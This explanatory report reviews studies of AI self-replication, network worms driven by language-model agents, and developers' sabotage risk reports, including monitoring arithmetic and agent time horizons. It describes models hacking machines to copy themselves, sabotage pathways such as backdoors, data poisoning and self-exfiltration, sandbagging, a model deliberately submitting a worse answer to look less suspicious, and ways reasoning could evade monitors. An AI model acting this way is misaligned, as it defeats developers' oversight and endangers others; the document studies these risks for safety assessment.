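|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
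| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

Opus 4 could already break into the target every time, so better hacking would not have helped. Its main problem was moving the files. Opus 4.5 mostly solved that, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started responded. By Opus 4.6, no stage in the test was much of a bottleneck. This change took nine months, and a benchmark of hacking ability alone would not have shown it.

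The open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same as GPT-5.4. In a separate run, it spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help.

A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, but in only 9% and 6% on the second and third, which had different flaws. Even 6% might be enough for a population to grow. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. A successful replication took between 30 minutes and an hour. If each attempt took an hour, the copy could produce a successor in less than a day, provided that it could find enough suitable targets and none of its failures led to its detection.

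In the laboratory, each target had one easy flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues thought this search was probably the main bottleneck, since few servers on the internet have suitable processors.

Smaller models could make suitable machines much easier to find. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied replication on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

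A stronger model, GLM-5.2, could complete a simplified version of the whole process. Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman, writing for Anthropic in October 2026, estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate.

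Another experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), tested how a worm spread across a whole network using models small enough for a single graphics processor. The paper attributed these models' poor results in earlier tests mainly to a lack of knowledge, which a scaffold can supply, and the experiment gave them memory, tools and written guidance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises fifteen seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm copied itself to about 20 of them, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

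The worm also used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. A conventional worm can't do this because its method of attack is fixed, so the result is good evidence of adaptation. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable, and they did not try to make the worm hard to detect, so the experiment provides little evidence about stealth. Ordinary measures such as patching and isolating infected machines would still have blocked the worm's spread.

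### What still stands in the way

To replicate, the most capable models would have to steal their own secret weights, and how hard that is depends largely on the developer's security. No model stole its own weights from a well-defended company in these 2026 replication experiments. Open models, which are some months behind, don't face this obstacle. A closed model can also avoid it by spreading an open model, as Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade tests, although the copies would be less capable than the agent that made them.

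The need for money looks like a weaker barrier than it did in 2025. Agents could already use cloud providers' websites then, and an agent that breaks into machines doesn't have to pay for them. Identity checks may still stop some agents from using banks. Whether they do depends on how carefully the bank checks as well as how well the agent can fake a document, so a test against a simple simulated check can't show whether an agent would pass a real one.

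The supply of vulnerable machines is mostly outside an agent's control. An agent can use more of them if it is better at hacking or if its model is smaller, but owners who install updates and separate their networks reduce the number it can reach.

Persistence is the least tested stage. The Palisade and worm experiments included no defenders who noticed the agent and responded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down services to reclaim resources, but a human investigator would be much less predictable. METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation suggests that persistence is still a bottleneck there. Investigating would be harder outside a company's own computers, because nobody can inspect every internet-connected device, such as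 a smart oven.

A simple model shows how much depends on the defenders. Zhou and Freeman expected a population on cheap devices to double in a matter of days. Suppose that it doubles every four days when nobody interferes. Each copy then produces about 0.17 new copies a day (ln 2 ÷ 4), and the expected number of successors it leaves is

R = 0.17 × average lifetime in days

If R is above 1, the population tends to grow, and if it is below 1, the population dies out. The break-even lifetime is about 5.8 days. For the same skill at copying, R is about 1.7 if defenders take ten days on average to remove a copy, and about 0.87 if they take five.

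Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. This figure doesn't measure the average life of a copy, and home devices may go unchecked for much longer. But it suggests that the outcome could depend on fairly ordinary differences in how quickly people respond.

Early luck also matters. If R is 1.7, rates are constant, and copies survive or fail independently, a population that starts from one copy still has about a 58% chance of dying out, compared with about 0.4% for one that starts from ten. Stopping the first few copies is therefore far more effective than removing the same number later.

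The assumption that copies fail independently is the most likely to be wrong, and if it is wrong, that would often help the defenders. If many copies rely on the same flaw or provider, one patch or closed account could stop them all. To survive, the agent would need to have already spread its copies across different systems, or to find a new way in before the old one closed.

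## What would an AI need to sabotage its own developer?

An AI would need to act without anyone noticing, usually more than once, and to judge which opportunities were worth the risk. It would also need technical skill, which was a serious obstacle in 2025 but much less of one by the spring of 2026. Anthropic's arguments changed accordingly. In 2025, the company argued that its best Claude model was too unreliable to carry out serious sabotage. By August 2026, it argued mainly that its models could not do so undetected.

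Sabotage avoids much of the difficulty of replication because the agent already has the access it needs. But people and automated monitors watch the agent work and can compare what it did with what it was asked to do.

### What each kind of sabotage takes

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 described eight pathways through which a model could contribute to a later catastrophe. Two of them concern other AI developers and governments. For the other six, which are inside Anthropic, the company rated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single action would be.

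| Pathway | What the AI would do | Frequency | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance | Do safety research slightly badly, over and over | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage | Corrupt a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Code backdoors | Leave weaknesses for later models to exploit | Low | High |
| Data poisoning | Alter the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
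| Self-exfiltration | Copy weights to an outside computer and operate there | Low | High |
| Rogue internal deployment | Run unmonitored on the company's own computers | Moderate | High |

Each of these pathways requires either many actions or difficult ones. To mislead Anthropic's research with a handful of changes, for example, a model would have to find very important experiments that nobody would check carefully. Anthropic tries not to rely on any single result, so one false finding would seldom be enough. Success would depend mostly on strategic judgment, and better programming skills would help only a little.

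Pathways that need many actions require extreme consistency because each action adds a chance of detection, just as each extra copy of an agent does. To have an even chance of taking a thousand independent actions unnoticed, an agent would need about a 99.93% chance of going unnoticed each time.

Monitoring doesn't have to be very good to stop a plan made up of many suspicious actions. If a plan takes 300 such actions, a monitor that catches only 1% of them has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic expected that a few clear detections would be enough for it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely.

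This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to diffuse underperformance, because each action looks like an ordinary mistake. People are unlikely to investigate a slow program or an unpromising idea, and a model may be able to produce one without reasoning about it in words. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection here and relied mainly on its evidence that Opus 4.6 had no inclination to hold back. It also expected the damage to be limited while people still reviewed the work, and estimated that selective underperformance would at most quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

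A model would still have to keep its failures close to its normal error rate, but this pathway has no obvious capability bottleneck.

### Too unreliable to do much damage

Anthropic (2025) first made a full argument of this kind in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed Claude Opus 4. The report was practice for stronger models, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 fell below the capability threshold at which the company's safety policy would depend on such an argument.

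Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It also claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

Anthropic's argument depended mostly on the model's unreliability, because that also supported the other claims. A model that often made obvious errors would have trouble concealing a motive across thousands of conversations. Anthropic's evidence came from capability tests, informal observations by early users and the model's similarity to its predecessors. The limitation would disappear once a model could work reliably for much longer.

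In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. It accepted the claim about unreliability and mostly accepted the other two. But it thought an expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts, might already make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks of an hour or more. METR didn't consider this dangerous, because the scaffold would be impractical and the resulting abilities would still fall far short of what sabotage requires.

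METR also criticised Anthropic's difficulty ratings for the pathways. Anthropic had not explained how it rated research sabotage and data poisoning, whose difficulty depends largely on the developer's precautions. METR thought the AI systems of the time might conceivably manage such sabotage against a developer that took no precautions.

### Reasoning that never appears in text

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they act, and people and automated monitors can read this "chain of thought". Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide a dangerous motive everywhere, because it would have to work out how to do so without writing any of the plan down.

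METR replied that a model might not need a strategy. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, could teach a model never to mention certain goals. The model would then leave them out by habit, without having to plan it each time. METR called this kind of misaligned reasoning "instinctual". A model might learn in the same way to recognise a test and behave well during it, without writing down why.

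Such reasoning could be simple enough that a claim about complex tasks wouldn't cover it. METR therefore wanted Anthropic to be more precise, for instance by stating how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer complete it while covering its tracks.

The objection had some basis in how Anthropic had trained the model. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

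Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by sandbagging, or pretending to be weak, because the company would then give it less work and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR objected that a model might do it anyway, to hide its abilities or mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity or a more capable successor.

Anthropic had also argued that its efforts to make Opus 4 more reliable would make it hard for the model to fake unreliability. METR answered that this depended on what the training covered, because a model trained mostly on short tasks could still deliberately underperform on long ones.

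None of this changed METR's overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited and partly because of experience with earlier models. The weaker parts of Anthropic's argument therefore depended on the model's limited general abilities, which were the part most certain to change.

### Planning in plain sight

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer argue that its best model failed after tens of minutes. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. The model had also reached the top of most of the company's automated autonomy tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule much out.

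The argument now relied on both Opus 4.6's limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down (opaque reasoning) and its limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic's company-wide February *Risk Report* (2026) used the same claims and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

An elaborate plan takes a lot of thinking, and if the agent does that thinking in text, someone may read it. If the plan extends over many sessions, the agent has to either pass it on through messages that people and monitors can also read, or work it out again each time without writing it down. An agent that is poor at opaque reasoning (reasoning that doesn't appear in text) therefore can't make or continue such a plan without risking detection.

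The evidence on opaque reasoning was fairly reassuring. Without any written reasoning, Opus 4.6 had an even chance of solving maths problems that take a person about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did about as well. When researchers replaced Opus 4.6's written reasoning with a paraphrase, its maths results did not get worse, so it was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

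Filler text, such as a string of numbers, helped the model a little, so the model does some computation while processing text unrelated to the problem. Anthropic expected this computation to be much weaker than ordinary reasoning because nearly all of it has to happen in parallel, whereas the steps of a plan build on one another. But Anthropic had not broadly tested which sabotage tasks a model could do without written reasoning, and results on maths problems may not carry over to those tasks.

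The case that the model was limited in long-term planning was weaker, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The weaknesses they reported were more in judgment than in technical skill. They said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with normal ambiguity, to weigh the organisation's priorities and to change its approach when it learned something new.

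However, on a test of making code run faster, Opus 4.6 with a new scaffold achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than twice its result with the standard setup. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. The new scaffold had removed an apparent limit, and Anthropic conceded that its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy was more tenuous for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model.

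### The 18% result

The most direct measure of stealth in the February report was SHADE-Arena, a test that gives an agent an ordinary task and tells it to also complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning and a monitor could read it, and 16% of the time when it could not write out its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to give itself away.

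Anthropic also said that the test did not provide strong evidence. It had no clear threshold for concern and no human baseline, so nobody knew what score a skilled and careful person would get. The researchers had tried some different prompts but had not trained the model specifically for the task, so it might have been able to do better. They had read only a handful of the transcripts. Everything the model thought and did was also monitored during the test, while real work is not always monitored so fully.

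Opus 4.6 might also have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the model could do this in maths and programming, because it had been trained to do well at both. It had not been trained to do well at sabotage, so for those tests Anthropic had to rely on its general expectation that the model had no dangerous goals.

A score of 18% also doesn't mean that the monitor caught the other 82%, because an agent can fail the test by leaving the side task unfinished or never attempting it. The result is evidence that Opus 4.6 rarely combined competence with stealth, but Anthropic couldn't use it as a detection rate for its own offices.

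Anthropic named several findings that would undermine its argument. A SHADE-Arena score above 60% would clearly be a reason for concern. A new method that more than halved the model's 82% failure rate would be too, because it would raise the success rate above 59%. Anthropic would also have to reconsider its argument if a new model could do far more of its reasoning outside readable text, or if there were evidence that a model no stronger than Opus 4.6 could steal weights or leave a lasting backdoor.

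A model could be much stealthier than Opus 4.6, which succeeded 18% of the time, and still fall short of the stated 60%. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 55% of the time would succeed at two such tasks in a row about 30% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic gave METR fuller access for its review of this report. METR (2026) saw five passages that the company had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. According to its executive summary (2026), METR's main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, the tests and audits Anthropic uses to look for dangerous goals.

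An assessment's sensitivity is the chance that it would find a problem if there were one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous goal before it is assessed, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would detect 95% of models with such a goal, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.3%. If it would detect only half, the chance is still about 2.6%. A clean result is therefore less reassuring the better the model could hide a dangerous goal, and Anthropic's best evidence about that ability was a test it did not consider strong.

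### Able to do the work, but not unseen

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dropped most of the argument that the company's models were too weak in general. It judged that the model might be capable of every task required by the pathways in the report, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The remaining argument was that the model would struggle to do those tasks covertly and get them right without practice. The update divided the abilities needed for this into three: opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

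The evidence on opaque reasoning resembled February's, but a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the software that assigned rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for reasoning that looked good. Anthropic didn't know how much this had affected the model.

The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic had cited the lack of any direct pressure of this kind as one reason to trust that model's written reasoning. METR had raised the same issue about Opus 4 the year before, so this was the second time the problem had come to light after Anthropic had offered reassurance about it.

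Secret keeping means acting on something without mentioning it. When earlier models wrote long chains of thought, they almost never completed a SHADE-Arena side task undetected. Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. The 18% for Opus 4.6 is not directly comparable because it was not limited to attempts with long reasoning. On a private test that better resembled Anthropic's own work, Mythos Preview did about as well as its predecessor.

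In another test, each model was told to keep a password secret while an investigating agent tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could keep the password secret reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

Careful and decisive action is small-scale strategic judgment. The model has to recognise a good opportunity, act on it and leave the bad ones alone. Researchers tried prompts telling Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of staying unnoticed. With the most effective prompt, it chose just one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. The same prompt made its attempts less successful on the private test, so the SHADE-Arena result may have been luck.

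Even with a 35% success rate, an agent would usually fail at the opportunity it had judged to be its best. Anthropic also tested whether models could misbehave so rarely that testers would probably never see it, with a harmless action standing in for the misbehavior. Mythos Preview was worse at this than the two models before it, and none of the three managed it under realistic conditions.

### How far to trust the stealth tests

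Anthropic had only moderate confidence in these results. None of its tests closely matched the tasks in its pathways. Anthropic also put the secret in the model's instructions, which probably made it harder to keep than a goal the model had absorbed during training. Both problems limit what a low score can rule out.

Better elicitation is hard for this kind of skill. With most tests, developers can train a model on similar tasks to find out how well it could do. But training a model to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning would teach it an evasive skill it might never have developed otherwise, and its score would be unrealistically high. Without such training, the score may be too low. Anthropic suggested training a model to have a hidden goal and then checking whether the goal showed during ordinary work.

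Anthropic thought sandbagging unlikely because scores on the side-task tests had changed plausibly from one model to the next. To fake that pattern, Mythos Preview would have had to aim for a believable score without writing about it. But its poor results on the password and rare-action tests were surprising, and in one transcript from a different test, it deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious. One case doesn't establish a consistent strategy, but it is an example of behaviour that is hard to rule out with the stealth tests.

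The company also became less confident in several protections. For self-exfiltration, it downgraded internal monitoring from a moderate to a weak safeguard. It stopped listing the model's limited ability to fund itself as a separate reason for reassurance, although it still thought a lasting operation outside the company would be near or beyond the model's limits.

For a rogue internal deployment, Anthropic downgraded the evidence about motive. Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions to get past an obstacle, and it might conceivably start an unmonitored copy of itself just to avoid a restriction on its permissions. That would take much less planning than a hostile deployment, because the agent would be pursuing the task it was given. It would probably also be easier to find, since the model usually didn't try to hide such workarounds.

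Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. The argument for low risk would fail if a model became reliably good at covert work. This time, Anthropic didn't name a score that would count as reliable. It said only that it would probably repeat the analysis for any training run that might change the conclusion.

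### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 extended the question to agents at four companies. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust against people trying to find it and shut it down.

Starting a rogue deployment takes different skills from sustaining one. To start one, an agent needs system administration skills, suitable permissions and a period when nobody is paying attention. Agents have the skills, and companies often give them the permissions and leave them unwatched. To sustain one, an agent has to account for the computing power it uses, anticipate where investigators will look and decide when to lie low. These tasks require the strategic judgment, stealth and understanding of adversaries that METR found lacking.

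Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos Preview a month earlier. It doubted that the model could act coherently and covertly for several months while coping with both existing and new safeguards. Most agents don't know what monitoring is in place, and Anthropic found that they were generally bad at guessing. It is reassuring that the two assessments agree, but they are not fully independent because Anthropic's models were among those METR examined.

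These weaknesses may last longer than weaknesses in programming. A developer can automatically reward an agent when its program passes a test, but it is much harder to score whether an investigator would have become suspicious three weeks later. But agents could learn some of the judgment they need from legitimate work, such as managing long projects, where they have to decide which risks are worth taking.

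A small rogue deployment could still matter if it did something irreversible before anyone found it. Most sabotage of research or code can be fixed if people discover it quickly enough, but stolen weights can't be taken back. Anthropic therefore considered monitors that review an agent's actions afterwards unsuitable for irreversible harms, which need safeguards that block the action beforehand. An agent that only had to stay hidden for an hour would need far less stealth and judgment than one that had to stay hidden for months.

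METR's finding is about agents from early 2026. Since then, METR has reported rapid progress in skills relevant to AI research. This progress probably makes a deployment easier to start, but we can't tell from it how much better agents have become at hiding one.

### One claim that supports many others

Anthropic's next assessment, its August *Risk Report* (2026), covered Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. The report opened its case on misalignment by claiming that Anthropic's models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the supporting evidence was that the models were poor at reasoning opaquely, at leaving things out of their chains of thought, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act.

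Anthropic broke the risk down into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects much of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, it multiplied three quantities:

risk = p × h × u

where p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

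A lack of covert ability keeps both p and u low. If models can't hide misalignment, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that they aren't misaligned, which lowers p. Monitors are also likely to catch harmful actions, which lowers u. If models have more covert ability than claimed, both p and u rise. Suppose p is 1% and u is 10% for a model that can't hide well, but 5% and 80% for one that can. The risk from the second model would be 40 times higher for the same h.

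These numbers are only illustrative, but the dependence is real. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic accepted that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. Anthropic listed this possibility first among its limitations. It also warned that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grew, and that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed.

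Models' general weakness was even less reassuring by this stage. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use and was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a very low risk from the pathways it had considered, but it rated that risk "low" because of the greater uncertainty.

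Mowshowitz thought the claim about covert ability was probably true for now, but he doubted the evidence for it. Most of that evidence came from evaluations, and a model good at covert action might also be good at recognising an evaluation. The argument is partly circular, since low scores on stealth tests are convincing only if the model isn't stealthy enough to fake them. Evidence from real work would help, because a model hiding its ability would have to do so across many tasks that nobody designed as tests.

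That kind of evidence depends on monitors noticing. Anthropic argued that a model would probably need several attempts to cause serious harm, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, and that the company would detect at least one and respond in time. Mowshowitz was sceptical, noting that Anthropic had missed unintended internet access in one of its evaluations until a retrospective review. He also doubted that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, where a single success may be enough.

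His objection is strongest for misalignment that affects much of a model's behaviour. If Anthropic had failed to notice something so widespread, it would have little reason to trust the same monitoring to contain the harm. Anthropic itself considered it only "somewhat likely" that it would limit the harm in that case.

In its October review of the August argument, METR could not examine these questions as deeply as in its earlier reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Access matters a great deal when assessing a claim about covert ability, because the relevant facts may lie in how the company trained the model. METR learned about the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought only because it could ask Anthropic a follow-up question.

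## How reliable are agents over long tasks?

The best public agents succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, at least when a computer can check the answer. They are nearly certain to succeed only at much shorter tasks, probably ones that take a person minutes. Anthropic's 2025 argument that its model became unreliable after tens of minutes of work is therefore out of date for scenarios where an agent can fail and still continue. A similar limit may still apply where a single failure ends the attempt.

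### How small errors add up

When every step of a task has to succeed, the chances of success at the steps multiply, as in Kremer's model. If an agent gets each of n independent steps right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is

P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If the probability is 0.999, it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time and the 1,000-step task 37% of the time.

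To find the longest task that the agent completes half the time, set P to 0.5 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)

The approximation works when p is close to 1. Halving the error rate then doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

| Success at each step | Steps the agent can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
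| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely register on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the tasks the agent can feasibly complete by more than 6,000 steps. A rise from 50% to 90% would look much larger on the same test and add only about six steps. Evaluators who test only short tasks can therefore miss most of the progress in how long a task agents can handle.

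Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes repair it, so the formula is only a starting point.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The steps in a real task are hard to count because one agent may do in a single command what another does in twenty. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would.

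METR then runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here P is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which P equals 50% and 80%.

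The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer could finish in two hours on the first day.

When METR measures the length of a task, it counts only work that is hard to split into smaller tasks. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would therefore count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Searching many programs for a flaw may also consist of many short tasks, so an agent could do a great deal of it without a long time horizon.

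On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length.

### The 27-hour horizon

Kinniment and colleagues reported in their November 2026 update that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

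METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. At the start of the year, METR (2026) had expanded its task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 tasks took eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks was unreliable.

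Small choices in the analysis also matter more when there are so few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. In late November, the forum user ErnestScribbler tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change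 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

If the estimates of how long tasks take humans are all off by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by the same factor and the doubling time does not change. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and progress would seem slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

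Two other biases affect the horizon estimates in opposite directions. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its human completion times are probably longer than those of professionals who already know the project, which would make the horizons too high.

The time a task takes people, even when measured correctly, is an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential trend.

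### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier ones. The November update also included some tasks that required judgment, and models were weaker on those, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from AI companies suggest the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use agents. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from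 Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses the company figures to argue that forecasters rely too heavily on benchmarks. He calculated that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated figures were converted from scores on a different index and are not METR measurements. A list of real assignments may also include some that nobody could complete. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans alone, which changes horizons by a factor of two or three.

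In a threat scenario, the programming an agent does might resemble METR's tests, while its dealings with people and unfamiliar organisations would be closer to the messy work.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how an agent would do at other task lengths. He suggested that the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent's 50% horizon, T, is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

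P = 0.5^(t/T)

With a half-life of 27 hours, an agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of human work. To find the task it completes 80% of the time, solve for t:

t = 27 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 27 × 0.322 ≈ 8.7 hours

For 99% success, the multiplier is 0.0145, which gives a task length of about 23 minutes. An agent's chance of failing, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying, doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. An agent that has worked on a task for 20 hours without failing is as likely to get through the next 27 hours as one that has just started.

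The half-life model was a good first approximation, but it probably overestimated reliability on short tasks. Given GPT-5's half-life of 137 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, whereas METR's figure was 25 minutes (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025).

Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that an agent's failure rate probably falls during a task. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

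One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent tends to fail early on tasks it can't do at all, so the attempts still running later are mostly on tasks it can do. The average failure rate therefore falls as attempts go on, even if the agent never gets better at any particular task.

A second parameter, κ (kappa), allows for this:

P = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is Ord's original model. A lower κ means that the failure rate declines faster. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, puts κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons imply a κ of 0.67.

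The table applies three curves to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The second and third curves assume that the ratio between the agent's 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| Declining failure rate (κ = 0.67) | 4.9 hours | 3 minutes | 17% |
| METR's logistic curve | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 24% |

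The curves all have to pass through 50% at 27 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of eight. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

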